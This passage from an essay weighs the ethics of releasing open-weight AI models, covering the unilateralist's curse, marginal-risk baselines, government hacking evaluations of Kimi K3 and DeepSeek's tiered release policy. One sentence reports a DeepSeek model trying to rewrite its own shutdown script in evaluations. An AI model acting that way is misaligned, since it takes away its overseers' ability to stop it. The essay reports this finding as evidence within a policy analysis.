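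*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the LessWrong forum, objects that the curse has its full force only on groups that naively follow their own impressions, an important condition that people usually leave out. Suppose five groups each have a 75% chance of judging a release correctly, and the release was equally likely beforehand to be good or bad. If only one group is in favour, its judgment triples the odds that the release is good, and the other four judgments each divide them by three. The odds end up at 1 to 27, a probability of about 4%, so a group that learned it was alone in favour would be foolish to publish.

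But if every group reasoned like this and stayed silent, no group could infer what the others thought from their silence, and each would have reason to trust its own judgment again. The post's solution is for each group with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time, with a probability of about 15% if there are 15 equally accurate groups.

That helps, though less than the title suggests. With those numbers, a harmful release would still happen about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if every group followed its first impression. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, and the post recommends collaborating. A real group is unlikely to decide by rolling a weighted die, but it can roughly estimate how many others could have published and ask why they haven't.

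#### Deferring to a group decision

A group can also keep its own opinion but let others decide what happens, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They suggest that groups follow existing laws and customs where these prevent the curse, and otherwise press for a majority vote and accept the result. If a vote is impossible, a group should imagine one and publish only if it honestly expects most of the groups able to publish would vote in favour.

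Scientists did something like this in 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. *Coordinated Pausing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines how AI developers could pause together if one of them found dangerous capabilities in a model.

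This remedy is the most demanding for a reproducing group, because the group has to accept the verdict before knowing what it will be. The group also needs somebody to defer to. Özcan and colleagues saw OpenAI's decision to delay an open-weight model for safety reasons as a sign of a growing norm of testing before release, but testing first is a much weaker commitment than accepting other people's judgment of the results. National laws only partly fill the gap. If the United States forbids a release and China allows it, the more permissive country determines the outcome, so the curse reappears between governments.

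### Shared evidence

The calculation assumes that each group's errors are independent, which is often false for AI developers. If Anthropic publishes an evaluation of a model, every group that builds something similar will read it, and they may all miss a danger that Anthropic missed.

If half the variance in each group's error comes from a source they all share, a rough calculation puts the chance that at least one of five groups publishes the harmful model at about 0.41, down from 0.58, so the curse is weaker. But the chance that a majority wrongly favours publishing rises from 0.03 to about 0.11. If the groups made exactly the same errors, both figures would be 0.16, and it would make no difference whether one group decided or five voted.

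In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier draft of their paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledge in a note that real groups are likely to have overlapping information, and that allowing for it makes the mathematics far more complicated. Overlap doesn't justify acting alone, since the majority still does better unless the correlation is perfect. But it does mean that a group should look for independent evidence. If four developers all rely on one published evaluation, they provide little more evidence than the evaluation itself, and one outside team that tests the model by a different method may provide more than all four.

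### Different values and different safeguards

In the model, everyone agrees on what counts as a good outcome. AI developers and governments often don't, so they could accept the same estimate of the danger and still want different policies. An industry letter hosted by Microsoft (2026), which sells cloud hosting, argues for open-weight models partly on the grounds that they encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they depend on. According to Krywko, Xi Jinping has called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI, while American companies generally keep the weights of their best models private.

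In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) compared four policies, ranging from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Each policy came out best under some of them. Controlled access was best in 31.5% of cases when he gave little weight to the benefits of openness, such as privacy, competition and local control, but in only 6.5% when he gave them a lot of weight. These percentages count combinations of assumptions and are not probabilities, but they show that careful people can reach different answers without misreading the evidence.

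Differences in values widen the range of opinions, which makes it more likely that somebody will publish. A commenter on LessWrong therefore goes too far in concluding that, without a shared idea of the common good, there is no reason to expect too many unilateral acts. But these differences also remove the shared standard by which everyone could call the result a mistake. A group has reason to change its estimate when others have different evidence, but much less reason when they only have different values.

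It still needs to explain why the most permissive values among a handful of AI developers should decide for everyone else. A vote among the developers wouldn't answer this. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case where two of the three groups able to act favour acting, but nearly all of the millions of people affected oppose it, and suggest that the wider group might deserve the vote.

They also point out that some people could have acquired the ability to act, but thought it a bad idea and never did. This is a serious problem for votes among AI developers, because a team that decided against reproducing a withheld model would have no vote, while every team that went ahead would. Outsiders usually lack the information to judge a secret, but an AI model is easier to share safely because independent evaluators can test it through structured access without anyone publishing the weights.

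Groups can also have different safeguards. The 2016 paper treats an act as equally valuable whoever performs it, but a release with strong built-in safeguards may be better than one with none. A group with better safeguards can fairly count them in its favour if it allows for how easily others could remove them. But it can't assume that its confidence in those safeguards is free of the same kind of error.

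*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the name "unilateralist's curse" to a race in which those who most fear a disaster, and distrust their rival's precautions, have the strongest incentive to act first. That danger is real but differs from the usual unilateralist's curse, because it arises from competition and would remain even if every estimate were accurate.

### Blocking a good release

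The curse also works in reverse when one group can prevent a good act. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes ten fund managers who must all approve a grant. Nine like the project, but it fails because the tenth does not approve it. Bostrom and colleagues mention the veto held by each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

In the table, a beneficial release that needs all five groups to agree goes ahead only 42% of the time. At least one group wrongly blocks it the other 58% of the time, the same probability with which at least one group wrongly publishes the harmful release. A custom that nobody may publish until every capable developer consents would therefore replace wrongful publication with wrongful blocking. So would a rule that nobody may publish until the original developer does, if that developer can hold out forever.

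Blocking a release can also hurt people. Commey argues that withholding a model may delay the defenders of computer systems longer than it delays well-resourced attackers, who have other ways to get a substitute. Under the principle of conformity, a group should be as reluctant to block a good act alone as to perform a bad one alone. So an original developer that objects to a release should also doubt its own judgment when nearly every informed outsider supports the release.

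However, a mistaken veto is generally easier to correct than a mistaken release, because the groups can vote again later but nobody can recall published weights. That supports some preference for waiting, though not a permanent veto, and the preference should be weaker where delay itself does lasting damage.

### The original developer's own release

The formula doesn't depend on who built the model first. When Moonshot promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3, it made a decision for everyone, just as the Brown students had. Critics can reasonably ask why groups that reproduce models should hold back if original developers publish whenever they like.

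The principle applies to both, so an original developer should also ask whether others have held back a comparable model, and why. Sometimes it will learn little, because companies that sell access to their models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, have commercial reasons to keep the weights private anyway.

If only the original developer has the model, the unilateralist's curse does not strictly apply. The chance of a harmful release in the example is 0.16, because only one group can make the mistake. This is also the best argument for letting the original developer decide for everybody, and it doesn't require the developer to be wise. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule under which the tallest person able to act decides and everyone else goes along, which works because it leaves only one chance of error. A rule that the first group to build the model decides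 would work the same way, and would cut the chance of a harmful release from 0.58 to 0.16.

The original developer may gain financially by publishing or by withholding, and the rule of deferring to it does not correct for that bias. Choosing who decides by an unrelated trait, such as height, would at least not favor a group with a financial stake. A majority vote among five independent groups would reduce the chance of a bad release to 0.03 and block fewer good ones. Deferring to the original developer is therefore a poor substitute for a joint decision, though it is better than letting each group decide alone when no other method is available.

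### Conformity and mistaken consensus

The best-known objection to the principle is that majorities are often wrong. Bostrom and colleagues admitted in the 2013 draft that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. The published version keeps another awkward case, that of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved.

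In *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, Hornbein (2020) builds on such examples to argue that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things already hold people back, so a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. He thinks people who want to stop something should point to specific harms. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) raises the similar possibility that people already conform by instinct to about the right degree.

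Bostrom and colleagues reply that history may be a biased sample, because people remember the lone dissenters who turned out to be right. They accept that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. If so, removing the curse while the deference remained could make things worse. But they think science now rewards originality so heavily that the old bias against acting alone may have mostly disappeared.

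So it matters what other checks exist in a field. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme risks, badly regulated areas and new technologies, and wrote that future AI would fit all three categories. He also thought that small companies needed to worry less, since governments could more easily regulate their products away afterwards. This doesn't apply to a small company that publishes model weights, because no regulator can retrieve the copies.

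Some things discourage AI releases, including the profits that companies make by keeping their best models closed. But discouraging most developers does little good if the most willing one is unaffected, because that one decides whether a release happens. Hornbein's evidence that people in general are too timid is therefore less relevant than it seems. He is right, though, that the curse can't replace evidence of harm. A group can use it to decide how far to discount its own favourable estimate, but if the evidence for a release is strong enough, the estimate will still be positive.

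A more troubling objection is that conformity helps groups that are already powerful stick together. Bostrom and colleagues made this point in the 2013 draft and compared such groups to a cartel of mafia bosses that any one boss could break. A few leading AI companies that agreed not to publish weights might reduce a real danger while also protecting their own sales. The remedy is to let more people decide, including outside researchers and the public who would bear the risks. Bostrom and colleagues use the same idea to explain why Ellsberg may have been right, since many people outside the government would probably have voted for the leak.

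Conforming also leaves a group free to argue. One commenter on Hornbein's essay summarized this as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". A team that believes the others are wrong about a model can publish its reasons and most of its test results, and invite outsiders to check them, while keeping the weights private. Galileo had to publish his theory to argue for it, but a team can make most of its case without releasing the weights. If it persuades the others, it can release the model later, having lost some time.

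## The argument that someone else will release it anyway

While a team holds its model back and tries to persuade the others, one of them may publish an equal model, and the waiting will have achieved very little. Many people take this as a reason not to wait in the first place. The Brown students did so in 2019, when they said that OpenAI's delay offered little protection because so many people could replicate GPT-2. The full argument runs like this:

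1. An equally capable model will soon be public whatever this group does.
2. So publishing this one changes little.
3. So publishing it does little wrong, even if the model is dangerous.

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) examines the same reasoning in a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if nobody did this work, but says somebody else will do it if he refuses. Glover thought the excuse shabby but hard to refute. If the replacement is certain and would do as much harm, a person who judges acts by their consequences seems bound to accept the excuse. Glover doubted that it holds as often as people claim, because they overlook side effects such as the example they set. He also considered the opposite view, which he took from Solzhenitsyn, that a person must never take part in an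 evil even if it will happen regardless. He was wary of this view too, because it can put a person's own moral purity ahead of what happens to everybody else.

The argument that someone else will release a similar AI model anyway needs to be checked against the facts, because a rival model may come many months later, have better safeguards, or never come at all. The argument is stronger for someone deciding whether to work at a weapons laboratory, which can fill a vacancy within weeks with somebody just as able.

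### How far open models lag

The best measurements of how soon an equally capable model would appear concern hacking, and come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. A data analyst with no security training could do the easiest, while the hardest usually require someone with ten years' experience. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks.

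GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models (whose developers keep the weights private) from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag behind closed models was six to ten months, so it has narrowed.

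These figures cover only hacking, and AISI warns against applying them to other abilities. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Moonshot's model was about six months behind the closed frontier overall, and at least four months behind. He wrote within days of the launch, when few people had been able to try the model. Even so, his guess is more careful than the Axios claim he criticises, which relied on one leaderboard to conclude that China had just erased America's lead.

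The lag of four to seven months starts when the closed model comes out, so a group that releases a copy some time after that would be early by less than the full lag. If the group finishes its copy three months after the closed model's release and the lag holds, an open equivalent is due in one to four months anyway.

But the lag may not hold. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and says its results do not predict whether open models will repeat them. Applying the lag mechanically would put open equivalents between August and November. In the meantime, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, Alibaba and Tencent have also released advanced models with less ability to help attackers.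 If those claims are true, some of the companies most likely to publish the next dangerous model have decided to limit its abilities, and forecasts based on their past behaviour will be too confident.

### What an earlier release costs

Suppose a group thinks it 80% likely that a rival will publish an equal model in 4 months, and that otherwise one will appear in 12. If the group waits, the average time until the model is public is

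0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 months

So by publishing today, the group makes the model available 5.6 months earlier on average. That is more than the four months it probably has in mind, because the wait would be much longer in the less likely case that no early rival appears. The average also depends on estimating the chance of an early rival honestly. If that chance is really 40%, the average rises to 8.8 months, and a group that has spent a year building a model will be tempted to overestimate the chance.

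Whether 5.6 months matters depends on what people do with them. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get an equivalent without the safeguards. Say that defenders have just started on this and need six months. If the group publishes today, attackers have the model for six months while the repairs are unfinished. If it waits, they have two such months when the rival publishes in month 4, and none when the next model arrives in month 12. The average is

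0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 months

Even if a rival release is 80% likely, publishing now nearly quadruples the period of exposure. But if defenders can't access the closed model or don't use it, waiting mostly postpones the harm, and Commey's worry that withholding slows defenders more than attackers becomes serious.

The calculation also has to use the probability that the rival will publish if the group holds back, because rivals watch one another and may change their plans. If the rival's probability of publishing falls from 80% to 30% once the group announces that it will wait, the average delay grows to 9.6 months. Two groups can each be certain that the other is about to publish, when both plan to publish only because of that belief.

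Something like this happened with GPT-2. Releases that people had called inevitable helped bring about later ones, as when the Grover team published its largest model once similar ones were public.

People who make the argument also tend to apply it only to the harms of a release. If an equal model will be public in a few months anyway, the research, competition and cheaper access this release offers will be available by then too. A group can't discount the harms of publishing on these grounds and still count the full benefits.

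### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The second step of the argument, that the release changes little, is a claim about marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out how to assess it. They ask an assessor to:

1. identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how;
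2. establish how large the risk already is without open models;
3. establish which defences already exist;
4. produce evidence of the risk that open models add;
5. consider how easily people could defend against the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then checked earlier studies of misuse against this list and found that most left steps out. For example, a study might show that a model gives information relevant to making a pathogen, but not check whether a search engine gives the same information. For most kinds of misuse, they thought there was too little evidence to settle the matter. They judged the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low at the time, and the added risk from fake intimate images to be considerable. Their co-authors included staff of Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models and benefit if people think the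 added risk is small, but the method can produce results that favour either side. The judgement about software flaws is now out of date, given what AISI has measured since.

The result of assessing a new release depends heavily on the baseline. An assessor can compare the release with a world without AI, with the open models already in circulation, or with closed models that people can use only behind their safeguards. Comparison with existing open models favours developers who publish weights, because the new model usually adds little to what those models can already do. Companies that sell guarded access benefit more when an unguarded model is compared with having no AI at all.

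When a group is deciding whether to release a model, the relevant comparison is with the best option an attacker would have without it. That might be an older open model with its refusals removed, or a closed model whose filters the attacker can sometimes get past. Comparing the release with a world without AI instead measures the danger that all releases have created together. People who confuse the two comparisons end up blaming one group for the whole field's risk, or excusing the whole field because each group added little.

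GPT-4 illustrates how much the release date matters. When OpenAI launched it in March 2023, the strongest downloadable text model was probably Meta's LLaMA, which was clearly weaker and which someone had leaked after Meta offered it to researchers. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B and described it as competitive with GPT-4, though Meta had an incentive to say so because it wanted developers to adopt the model. If that claim is roughly right, a group that had published an equivalent of GPT-4 without safeguards at launch would have made such a model available about 16 months earlier.

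| Compared with | GPT-4-class weights published in March 2023 | The same weights published in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Adds everything GPT-4 can do for an attacker beyond a search engine | Adds the same |
| Existing open models | Adds a great deal, since none came close | Adds almost nothing |
| Closed models behind safeguards | Gives attackers the best model of its day without filters, monitoring or bans | Adds little, since much stronger unguarded models are free to download |

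As of December 2026, GPT-4 is 45 months old, more than six times the longest lag behind closed models that AISI measured for GLM-5.2. Someone who wants help with hacking can already download GLM-5.2, which is roughly level with closed models from late 2025 and early 2026. A small team that published a GPT-4-class model today would therefore do almost no harm and need little justification.

A released model's hardware requirements and price could add risk, as well as its ability. A version that ran on a phone would reach people who can't rent a server. AISI estimated that one long attack on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro got less far into the network, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5.

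The December case does not show that the March release would have been harmless too. The December release is safe mainly because the world has had nearly four years to learn about such models and because better ones are already public. The March release would have taken away 16 months of that time.

### The Kimi K3 evaluation

Kimi K3 was a much closer case because it was the strongest open-weight model when Moonshot released it. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it jointly and published their assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) on 23 July, days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The US government has an interest in American companies staying ahead, so the British involvement and the use of a public benchmark make the results easier to trust.

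The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench, developed by Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is given each flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. It gets credit for each stage it reaches, up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target.

The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to work through 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts.

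| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They call the results preliminary. The simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for triggering alarms and a path deliberately built in for the attacker. Moonshot's hosting arrangements also limited which tests the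 institutes could run.

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploit development or network attacks. The institutes tested only hacking, and they report nothing that the safeguards blocked. This weakens one objection to publishing the weights, since the hosted version was already helping with attacks. But after publication, Moonshot could no longer correct this.

The US models did so well partly because the institutes had switched off the system-level safeguards that stay on in the public versions. The comparison therefore measures what the models can do, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary attacker can get from them. An attacker who could reliably get past the safeguards would have little use for Kimi K3. For an attacker they stop, the relevant comparison is with GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 scores about a third higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, gets six steps further into the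 network and occasionally completes the attack. That difference is the marginal hacking risk Moonshot added, and it is far from negligible.

According to thezvi, some people responded to the launch by telling American companies to remove their filters, arguing that such capabilities could no longer be contained and the companies might as well release more powerful models. The scores don't support this argument, because the public model failed to gain full control on any of the 41 flaws, while the models with safeguards succeed on about half of them.

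Filters on closed models may slow open models down. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than in general because it learned partly from the outputs of a Claude model whose filters block advanced hacking requests. Whether Moonshot trained it this way is disputed. If it did, how soon an equal open model appears depends partly on how well closed developers guard their own models.

### Many small steps

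Suppose that three groups each publish a model that raises the total risk by 10% over what the previous release allowed. Each can truthfully say that it added only a little. But

1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331

so together they have raised the risk by 33%. After eight such releases it has more than doubled. The figures grow like this only if every model offers something new, such as more skill, a lower price or easier use. A second copy of the same model adds next to nothing.

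Real releases often look like small steps. CAISI judged that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K3 followed eight months later, and thezvi points out that its preliminary score on a general index of ability was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. Yet Kimi K3 could sometimes carry out an entire simulated attack.

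Glover illustrated this kind of accumulation with a story. A hundred armed bandits descend on a village where a hundred people are about to eat, and each bandit takes one person's lunch. The next week they return with doubts about what they did, so each bandit instead takes a single baked bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit goes home satisfied that he has harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that harms too small to notice still have to count, each as a fraction of the whole.

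AI evaluations have a similar limit on the differences they can detect. On a test with 41 pass-or-fail tasks and a success rate of about 30%, the standard error is roughly 7 percentage points. A 10% relative improvement would raise the success rate by only 3 points, which such a test could easily miss. Six developers in a row may therefore each sincerely report no measurable increase in risk, even if each release adds some.

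A release that seems like a small step can also turn out to be a large one. Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, considers a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on the order, but each has a one in 25 chance of triggering it, so on average each purchase causes one more chicken to be ordered. If one in ten modest releases gives attackers a dangerous new ability and nobody can tell beforehand which it will be, the expected harm of each release is a tenth of the harm from that ability. Transformer likewise wanted DeepSeek to test even a probably harmless model like v3.2, because some later model will be dangerous.

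In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) attacked the assumption that an act is harmless if the harm would have happened without it. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can say that the man would have died anyway. If that excuse worked, it would work for both, and nobody would have done anything wrong. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

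Two companies that publish equally dangerous models in the same week are in a similar position to the two gunmen. Each could have held back and asked the other to do the same. Parfit's point is weaker against a latecomer. A team that publishes a GPT-4-class model in December 2026 can no longer coordinate with the groups that published such models years earlier. The inevitability argument is therefore much stronger when the other releases have already happened than when they are only predicted.

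### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek, which has published more influential open-weight models than almost anyone, has adopted a rule based on some of this reasoning. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on its website. The policy covers four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself without permission. The company decides separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights.

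For each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model at the time and with the leading closed models. The fullest account of the resulting tiers is 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, which is in Chinese.

| Tier | The model's ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
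| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model comes to DeepSeek's red lines; protections, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without service safeguards; consideration of a staged release; approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No publication unless the analysis shows a safety margin below the red lines, with an internal record of it; committee approval |

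TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the tier depends on each risk area separately rather than on an overall ranking. This is sensible because a model that is mediocre at most things may be very good at one dangerous thing. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), if DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability.

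Some evidence supports making a separate decision about releasing weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes an evaluation by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation and published the policy about a week later. People who download the weights can run the model without those filters, so a committee that saw only the 12% figure would have badly underestimated how often the model might do this after release.

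DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) says they come from teams including management, product, operations, safety and legal. DeepSeek may invite outside experts but doesn't have to. ChinaTechNews adds that the staff who evaluate models must be independent of those who manage releases, which helps, although both groups work for DeepSeek. The company built its reputation on free weights, so it has a commercial reason to publish as well as one to withhold. Exame notes that the policy has not yet led DeepSeek to close any particular model.

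Moonshot isn't bound by DeepSeek's rules, but they are easy to apply to Kimi K3. In July the model was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the closed models, which puts it in L2. Under the rules, Moonshot would have had to analyse the red lines and get a committee's approval before publishing the weights.

### Thresholds that move with rivals

A GPT-4-class model would have been in L3 in March 2023 and is in L1 now, although the model hasn't changed. That is the right result if the aim is to track marginal risk, but it also means every release by a competitor relaxes DeepSeek's conditions. For example, if DeepSeek is holding back an L2 model it considers too risky and a less careful company publishes a slightly stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 the same day.

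The open-weight reference point does restrain the leading developer. DeepSeek can't raise the level of publicly available models without reaching L2, where it has to ask whether the model is dangerous in itself, whatever rivals have done. Under this policy, the level can rise gradually without that check only when another developer raises it, which will often happen in a field with several strong open-weight developers.

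The reference to closed models is harder to defend. Suppose OpenAI launches a far stronger model that people can use only through a well-guarded service. A DeepSeek model may then drop from L3 to L2, which would remove the presumption against publishing it. Yet attackers can't download OpenAI's model, so an unguarded DeepSeek model would add just as much to their options as it would have before the launch. The best defence of the rule is that defenders can use the new closed model to repair weaknesses first, but the tier would change before they had time to finish the repairs.

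L1 has its own gap, because it compares models' ability but not their price. V4-Pro was worse at hacking than GLM-5.2 in AISI's tests, so a similar model published by DeepSeek today would fall into L1 for cyberattacks and need no red-line analysis, even though a long attack with V4-Pro costs about one-fortieth as much as with GLM-5.2. The comparison also requires good information about other companies' models, which is scarce. Actualno cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers had published safety test results.

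So the policy has to rely mostly on its red lines for restraint, and outsiders can't see much of them. DeepSeek says they rest mainly on expert judgement. ChinaTechNews points out that the policy sets no fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit the company to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. DeepSeek will review the policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. If its experts gradually get used to stronger public models, the red lines could rise along with the reference points, and nobody outside the company could tell.

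One requirement in the policy could prevent this. 程 reports that for every harm it identifies, DeepSeek must record the model's cumulative contribution to the risk as well as its marginal one. A cumulative figure is of little use unless it is measured from a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do with public models on a particular date. If the limit were 25% above that baseline, the first two of the three releases described earlier would pass, at 10% and 21%, and the third would fail, at 33%.

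The third group could fairly complain that it had added no more than the other two. But the harm depends on the total, and weighing no more than the other passengers doesn't entitle someone to board a full lift. The complaint is a good reason for developers to agree beforehand on how to share the remaining room. If only DeepSeek observed a fixed limit, Moonshot and the others could use up all that room.

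## Responsibility for what others do with a released model

Even if developers agree on how to share the remaining room for risk, most of the harm will come from people they have never met. A fraudster downloads a model, runs it on a rented server and tricks a company into paying a false invoice. The team that published the weights didn't want this and couldn't have picked him out from everyone else who downloaded them. It might defend itself like this:

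1. The fraudster chose freely and deliberately to commit the crime.
2. When someone freely and deliberately does harm, that person is responsible for it, and people who made it possible earlier are not.
3. So the team is not responsible.

### The intervening wrongdoer

The second premise comes from an old idea in law, which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. The fire is about to go out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that the stranger caused the forest fire and the smoker did not, because a free, deliberate act normally breaks the causal chain leading back to earlier people.

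There is a good case for limiting a supplier's responsibility for what others do with its product. Without some limit, a shop would be responsible for every stabbing with a kitchen knife it sold.

But Hart and Honoré were mainly explaining what people mean by the cause of a harm, and they accepted that someone can also be liable for wrongly giving another person the opportunity to do harm. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, although the owner had asked him to lock it. A thief came in and stole jewellery. The thief acted freely, yet the court made the decorator pay, because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out. The second premise is therefore false as a general rule. The thief's guilt doesn't reduce the decorator's either, since the thief can be fully to blame for the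 theft and the decorator for leaving the door unlocked.

Philosophers disagree about how far complicity extends. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), ties it to intentionally taking part in a shared project. On his view, a team that publishes a model for researchers is not complicit when someone uses it for fraud, but someone who sells the model to fraudsters as a tool for fraud is. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), think people can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose if they knowingly contribute to the wrong. How much blame they deserve then depends on how bad the wrong is, how much they knew and how much their contribution mattered. Their account fits AI releases better, because few groups that publish weights want crimes to happen but most know that some will. A group can also be careless without being complicit.

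### What the group could foresee and prevent

The team can't foresee which user will misuse its model, but it can often foresee that somebody will. Suppose that three million people download the weights and one in a million of them will use the model for a serious crime. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000 ≈ 0.95

and the expected number of criminals is three. The team is then in a different position from someone who lends a car to a neighbour with no reason to suspect anything.

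Foreseeing harm isn't enough to make someone responsible, since car makers know that people will die in their cars. It also matters how easily the group could have prevented the harm. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A person is careless who skips a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If a precaution would only reduce the harm, the comparison is with the amount it saves. Say that each of the three criminals would do $1 million of damage that he couldn't have done with any other model. A month of extra testing that costs $100,000 and leads to changes that prevent half the damage saves $1.5 million, so a team that skips it has been careless.

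The condition that the criminals couldn't have done the damage without the model is the marginal-risk question again. Because of it, a team that published a GPT-4-class model in December 2026 could foresee misuse and still owe very little. The formula also treats a stranger's loss as equal to the team's saving, which favors the team, because the company that paid the false invoice never agreed to that trade-off and may gain nothing from the model.

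### Weapons and textbooks

Critics of open weights often compare publishing them to handing a weapon to a stranger, while supporters compare it to publishing a chemistry textbook that some reader may use to make a bomb.

The weapon comparison fits most models poorly, because most people who download a language model want to write code or summarise documents, whereas a loaded gun has few uses. However, a gun seller has more control over who gets the product than a group that publishes weights, because the seller can check who the customer is and refuse the sale.

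The textbook comparison has limits even on the very broad view of free speech that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). Scanlon imagined a misanthropic inventor who finds a way for anyone to make nerve gas in a kitchen. He thought the law could stop the inventor from handing out the recipe, just as it could stop him from handing out samples of the gas. Scanlon mainly wanted to protect speech that leads to harm by giving people reasons, which they can weigh for themselves, whereas the recipe gives them an ability they lacked.

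An American court has ruled on a case close to Scanlon's. In 1993 a contract killer in Maryland murdered three people after following many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual from the publisher Paladin Press. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) a federal appeals court held that freedom of speech did not protect Paladin from a lawsuit by the victims' families. Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended the book to help criminals. Most groups that publish model weights could honestly deny any such intention, but somebody who removes a model's refusals and advertises the result for crime could not.

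The reader of a textbook also has to do the work, whereas a capable model can do much of it for the user, including the parts that used to take years of training. The comparison therefore gets weaker as models improve. It was fairly good for GPT-2, which could do little more than write passable prose.

### Why permanence raises the standard of care

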